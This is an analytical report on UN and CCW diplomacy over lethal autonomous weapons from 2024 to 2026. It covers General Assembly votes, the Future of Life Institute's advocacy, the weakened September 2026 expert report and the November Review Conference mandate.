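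Guterres's report came out in August 2024 and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. According to Munro and Hehir, the number of submissions was among the highest ever, and most called for negotiations. Egypt argued that a programmer might teach an algorithm what the laws of war allow, but never what is ethical. Fiji wanted to leave the CCW for a forum that could "aim higher, move faster" and include more countries.

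Austria then proposed a second resolution calling for two days of informal consultations in New York. Russia, India and some NATO members were wary, arguing that the CCW should remain the only venue. Munro and Hehir replied that governments had already discussed autonomous weapons in the Security Council, the Human Rights Council and UNESCO.

The First Committee approved the text in November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. On 2 December the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. India, previously opposed, abstained, as did China, Israel, Poland, Ukraine and others. Fiji also abstained, despite what its foreign ministry had written in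 a submission a few months earlier.

FLI published the draft resolution in its newsletter and had its guide delivered to embassies in New York shortly before the vote. In September it hosted an event in Berlin for German parliamentarians, diplomats and researchers, with Koh and Brakel on the panel. There is no evidence that these efforts changed any country's vote.

### The New York consultations, May 2025

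The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, and FLI staff attended. Guterres warned in a video message that time was running out, and Spoljaric asked governments to start negotiations. The meeting could not start them, because the Assembly had asked only for a discussion.

Munro and Hehir nevertheless called the meeting a "hard-fought victory", because it let governments discuss the weapons in a place where nobody had a veto. They reported that 20% of the attending states were outside the CCW and that some had never engaged with the subject before. This was a real but modest gain, because the other 80% could already speak in Geneva, and states outside the CCW, which make up about a third of the UN's members, were still under-represented in New York.

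The wider agenda may have mattered more, since delegates could discuss human rights, ethics, security and technological risks together. Munro and Hehir thought the meeting had shown governments that the law of war alone was too narrow a basis for rules.

It left open what supporters should do if the major powers refused to join. At a side event held by the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, one participant argued that a treaty without Israel, the United States, China and Russia was already the middle ground. Another wanted a treaty soon, regardless of who joined, to build a stigma against the weapons. Both spoke anonymously under the event's rules, and FLI quoted them in its newsletter without comment.

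### The 2025 resolution

In its next resolution, 80/57, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument that the Group of Governmental Experts was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged further exchanges and urged more countries to join the CCW. It scheduled no more meetings in New York and again did not open negotiations at the General Assembly.

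Supporters had spent three years building an alternative to Geneva, and the Assembly now sent the main task back there. They had reason to accept this, since the Assembly praised the "substantial progress" in the Group's draft, and a new forum might have given reluctant governments an excuse to stop working on it. The Assembly also avoided taking sides on a treaty. It noted Guterres's call for negotiations without endorsing it, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances, as opponents of a ban often argue.

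On 6 November the First Committee had approved the text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote in the full Assembly was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China, Poland and Türkiye were among those that abstained.

The number of abstentions halved from the year before. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine and India, among others, no longer abstained. But Israel moved from abstention to opposition, and the United States opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons for the first time. The text was cautious, so the American vote is hard to explain as a rejection of a ban. On the same day, according to the United Nations, the United States voted against a resolution that arranged informal exchanges on military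 AI in general. It was presumably objecting to a wider UN role in the subject, not just to the wording on autonomous weapons.

FLI has no documented role in the 2025 resolution. It published no issues of its autonomous weapons newsletter between late May 2025 and April 2026, so the newsletter did not report the vote at the time. The Assembly put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

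### FLI's tools for diplomats

In August 2024, FLI published its guide for new delegates, since diplomats change posts every few years and may have to learn the subject quickly. It mailed free copies to embassies and handed them out at that month's CCW session. The guide explains the weapons, rebuts common objections to a treaty, and compares the forums and regional declarations. It is a useful introduction, but it argues for a treaty throughout.

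FLI counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 10 against and 59 undeclared. The 119 include China, which supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons only "if and when conditions are ripe" and has abstained on the last two resolutions. FLI also included Norway because of its government's platform, although Munro and Hehir had reported from Vienna that Norway's delegation considered existing law sufficient. Many governments accept the idea of a treaty, but the count doesn't measure how many would vote to start negotiations now or accept FLI's proposed ban on targeting people.

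In March 2024 FLI launched Autonomous Weapons Watch, a database that uses public information to track weapons that armies have bought or used, or that companies are still developing. In April 2025 FLI added entries for missiles that seek out their own targets and a football-sized drone that explodes on its target. Munro and Hehir thought the missiles flew too fast for a distant operator to keep control. The database gives diplomats specific products to discuss, but manufacturers may exaggerate how much their weapons can do without an operator.

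The newsletter, which Munro and Hehir edit, began in the same month. It is for policymakers, journalists and diplomats, and combines meeting reports, weapons news and open advocacy. Eleven issues had appeared by May 2025. The tone is often mocking, especially about the CCW, and the editors once summed up a session there in a haiku about "veto gridlock". The newsletter is a quick way for readers without a delegate at the talks to follow them, but the editors select material that favours a treaty. In June 2024 they named five governments' submissions to Guterres's report as their favourites, and all five wanted new restrictions.

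In spring 2025, FLI released another film, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, about the diplomats trying to prevent the danger its first two films had dramatised. It includes interviews with Kmentt, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu and Sierra Leone's foreign minister.

### Working with Stop Killer Robots

The Stop Killer Robots coalition has more than 300 member organisations. No record confirms that FLI is one of them, and in 2018 FLI described itself and the coalition as unaffiliated. Their clearest joint event is still the 2017 screening of "Slaughterbots". Since then, they have attended many of the same meetings, and FLI's newsletter has quoted the coalition's staff and advertised its film screening in New York. FLI also relies on the coalition's research team, Automated Decision Research, for its information on governments' positions. There is no record of a formal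 partnership or jointly organised event during the General Assembly campaign.

There is also no record of a grant from FLI to the coalition itself. FLI did fund related work in 2015, the year of its first open letter on the weapons. It awarded a grant to Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, for a project with Article 36, a British organisation that belongs to the coalition. The money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk, according to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*. The project was meant to develop the idea of meaningful human control, the campaign's central concept, and to build a public database of semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36 would take the results directly to diplomats, according to the grant description published by the Future of Life Institute (2023).

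FLI and the coalition want similar treaties but emphasise different reasons. Stop Killer Robots' *Driving change since 2013* describes the coalition's aims as protecting human dignity and countering "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data for machines to process. FLI shares the moral objection, but its guide gives more space to accidental wars, assassinations, genocide, and attacks in which one person could kill thousands.

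If autonomous weapons became accurate and stayed rare, much of FLI's case about mass killing would weaken, but the coalition could still object to a machine choosing whom to kill. FLI's case may, however, appeal to governments that care little about human rights but fear that a rival or a rebel group will get cheap weapons. The General Assembly heard both arguments, and the 2025 resolution mentions human rights law as well as arms races, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups.

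## The 2026 talks and the failure to open negotiations

### The March session and the Anthropic dispute

The Group of Governmental Experts had two sessions left, in March and September 2026, to finish its "rolling text". The Group's Dutch chair had been revising this draft of elements for a future agreement since 2024. The Group's mandate was to write the elements "without prejudging" the nature of the agreement, so they could become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or go unused.

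Supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiating from this draft. Brazil had said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025. The number of countries passed 70 in the Group's final year, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates to work on the substance and leave the next step to the Review Conference in November, according to a United Nations transcript.

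Around the time of the March session, the US government was in an open dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. FLI used the dispute to argue that governments, not companies, must set the limits on such weapons.

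The dispute shows how little a company's refusal can achieve, because the customer can go to a competitor. The department soon reached an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic's objection was also narrower than FLI's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. Because a government wanted fewer limits in this case, FLI's argument only works if governments bind each other, which the United States was opposing in Geneva.

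American forces had already used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). This raises the question of how carefully a person must check each target that software suggests, which the Group's draft answered until September.

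### The September report

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, although the text was not yet public.

The definition had been one of the hardest parts. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The "and" could mean that a weapon must do all three things by itself, so a government could argue that a weapon falls outside the rules if a soldier programs in a target profile, because the soldier has already identified the target. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of the September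 report, asks in its subtitle whether the governments had reached "consensus without agreement".

The Group's drafts had two tiers, like FLI's proposal. The first tier prohibited only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, which existing law already forbids. The drafts did not include FLI's main addition, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and there is no sign that anyone added it at the end.

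The second tier, on human control, lost much of its content in the last session. Over roughly 15 hours behind closed doors, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to NV's summary of the Post's report. They also removed a clause on ethical considerations and a requirement that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The Post based its account on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed. Neither government commented.

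FLI lists predictability, reliability and moral judgement by a person among the requirements for meaningful human control. FLI therefore got the structure it wanted but lost several of the rules that would have made that structure effective.

Turkey still had reservations about the weakened text, and joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but regretted that it didn't reflect all the progress the Group had made.

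### New York, September and October

On 23 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, FLI cosponsored a forum at Nigeria House in New York. The other cosponsors were the ICRC, the UN Human Rights Office, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and six governments: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines. FLI was a formal partner in this forum, whereas its role in earlier conferences is often hard to establish.

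Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told the forum that the Review Conference must decide to begin negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that preserve meaningful human control but also assure states that restraint won't undermine their legitimate security interests. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the September report "not the ceiling" but "the floor".

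In the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), FLI's Anna Hehir argued that treaty negotiations were the clear next step because governments had already agreed on a draft by consensus. But some of them had agreed only because the draft didn't commit them to a treaty, so their consent was weak evidence that they would agree to negotiate one.

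Hehir also cited a survey that the polling company Dynata carried out with FLI, in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support in France and Germany was similarly strong. But it is easy to support controlling a weapon in general, and the 94% figure doesn't measure how many people would want their country to give up a weapon that Russia kept.

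On 29 October, the First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which was firmer than the previous year's reference to future negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so a government could support it and still oppose a treaty. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, but diplomats later counted all four among the states resisting binding rules.

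### Rival plans for November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious plan, which called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft of a legally binding protocol in 2027. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a one-year deadline and warned that a mandate without a specified outcome would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version on 23 October. It allowed fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, clearly favours a treaty, but his reports are among the most detailed on the talks.

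The large European states wanted a looser agreement. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Britain resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which drew on accounts by Politico and NPR.

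Peru's plan already compromised on speed, but not on the outcome. The European proposals allowed for at least some binding rules, while the American one ruled them out.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

The conference stalled before it reached any of these plans. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer, and it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that any party be able to have the observers' segment stopped. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two annual CCW meetings ended without an agenda as a result. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

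On 16 November, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda in the same dispute, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates met informally to get around the veto, but without observers. Russia had started a similar dispute in 2024, so it probably didn't create this one to stop a treaty. The dispute still used up time and left campaigners such as FLI outside the room.

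Supporters seemed to be in a strong position at first, although a single opposing state could block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the coalition's midweek count, equal to about three-quarters of the CCW's members if all 98 were parties. A clear majority backed Peru's plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

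*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the text then changed. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Peru's plan were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates haven't agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law, though few seemed to know what the term meant. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

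During the night, the majority dropped the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the conference had removed both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law. The expert group is to report back in 2028. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

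### "An empty agreement"

Max Tegmark, now chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". In FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he blamed the consensus rule and asked frustrated governments to "take the issue elsewhere". He also said that autonomous weapons are killing innocent civilians, a plausible claim that goes beyond the public evidence.

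Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement and proof that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", as The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported. Nakamitsu also saw it as progress. Thöni expected the talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

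The talks made some progress. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. The United States had wanted five years and accepted two. The word "elaborate" need not prevent a treaty. The General Assembly used it in a 2019 resolution, sponsored by Russia, that set up talks on a cybercrime convention, and it adopted that convention in 2024.

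But unlike the cybercrime resolution, which specified a convention, the CCW's mandate doesn't specify a legal form. Russia and the United States can block a text in the expert group, and they can block it again when the parties decide whether to adopt it as a protocol. The CCW adopted its last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Tegmark was too harsh in calling the agreement empty, but he was probably right to expect no binding rules from it.

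### What "elsewhere" could mean

Tegmark wanted governments to go "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", apparently meaning the UN General Assembly. A group of willing governments could also convene negotiations themselves. Just before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a "parallel process", modelled on those that produced the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

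Supporters of earlier bans have used both routes:

| Treaty | Who convened the talks | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada, after the CCW agreed only on restrictions | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and others |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway, after the CCW declined to negotiate a ban | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Brazil and others |
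| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | The General Assembly, by majority vote | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

The landmine talks show why this works faster. In October 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to return and sign one by the end of 1997. Those governments controlled the text. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and withdrew when the others refused, but it could not block the treaty, which 122 states signed in December 1997.

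The cluster munitions case most resembles the present one. A CCW Review Conference refused to open negotiations on a ban in November 2006, Norway immediately announced its own process, and governments adopted a treaty 18 months later. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru belonged to the small group that steered those talks, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the push for the nuclear talks. The governments that lost in Geneva therefore have experience in starting treaty talks outside the CCW.

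### A treaty without the major powers

An obvious objection to a treaty is that the countries building most of these weapons would not join. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions influenced some countries that didn't join. The legal trade in landmines almost disappeared, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But this restraint weakened when the weapons became useful again. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. The nuclear ban has had even less effect on non-members, and no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it.

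This is a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Landmines and cluster munitions were old weapons that many armies thought they could do without, while armies are now investing heavily in autonomy. A treaty would probably do little to restrain the United States, Russia or China in a major war.

A treaty without the United States could help limit the spread of the weapons, one of FLI's main worries. Members could forbid their companies to make or export prohibited weapons, or to supply components for them. How much this achieved would depend on whether states with large arms industries, such as France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Turkey, joined. If they didn't, the members would mostly be giving up weapons they didn't make. NATO members would also need to know whether they could still fight alongside American forces that used such weapons. The cluster munitions treaty allows joint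 operations with non-members, and a new treaty would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO members.

The objection is weaker because the CCW currently offers no realistic way to bind the major powers. In September, the United States and Russia would not accept even a non-binding text that required people to verify targets. Since a treaty that includes those two countries isn't available, supporters have to choose between strong rules for a smaller group and weak, perhaps voluntary, rules for everyone.

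If a separate process started now, reluctant governments could still argue that it undermines the CCW talks, and France and Germany might use those talks as a reason to stay away. Waiting until 2028 would keep more countries together but give armies two more years to integrate the weapons into their forces. The two processes can also run in parallel. CCW talks on a weaker cluster munitions agreement continued until 2011, three years after most CCW members had adopted the ban through a separate process, and ended without an agreement.

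As of 5 December, no government is known to have offered to host separate negotiations. The General Assembly could start them only with a new resolution, most likely in autumn 2027. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to Stanciuc.
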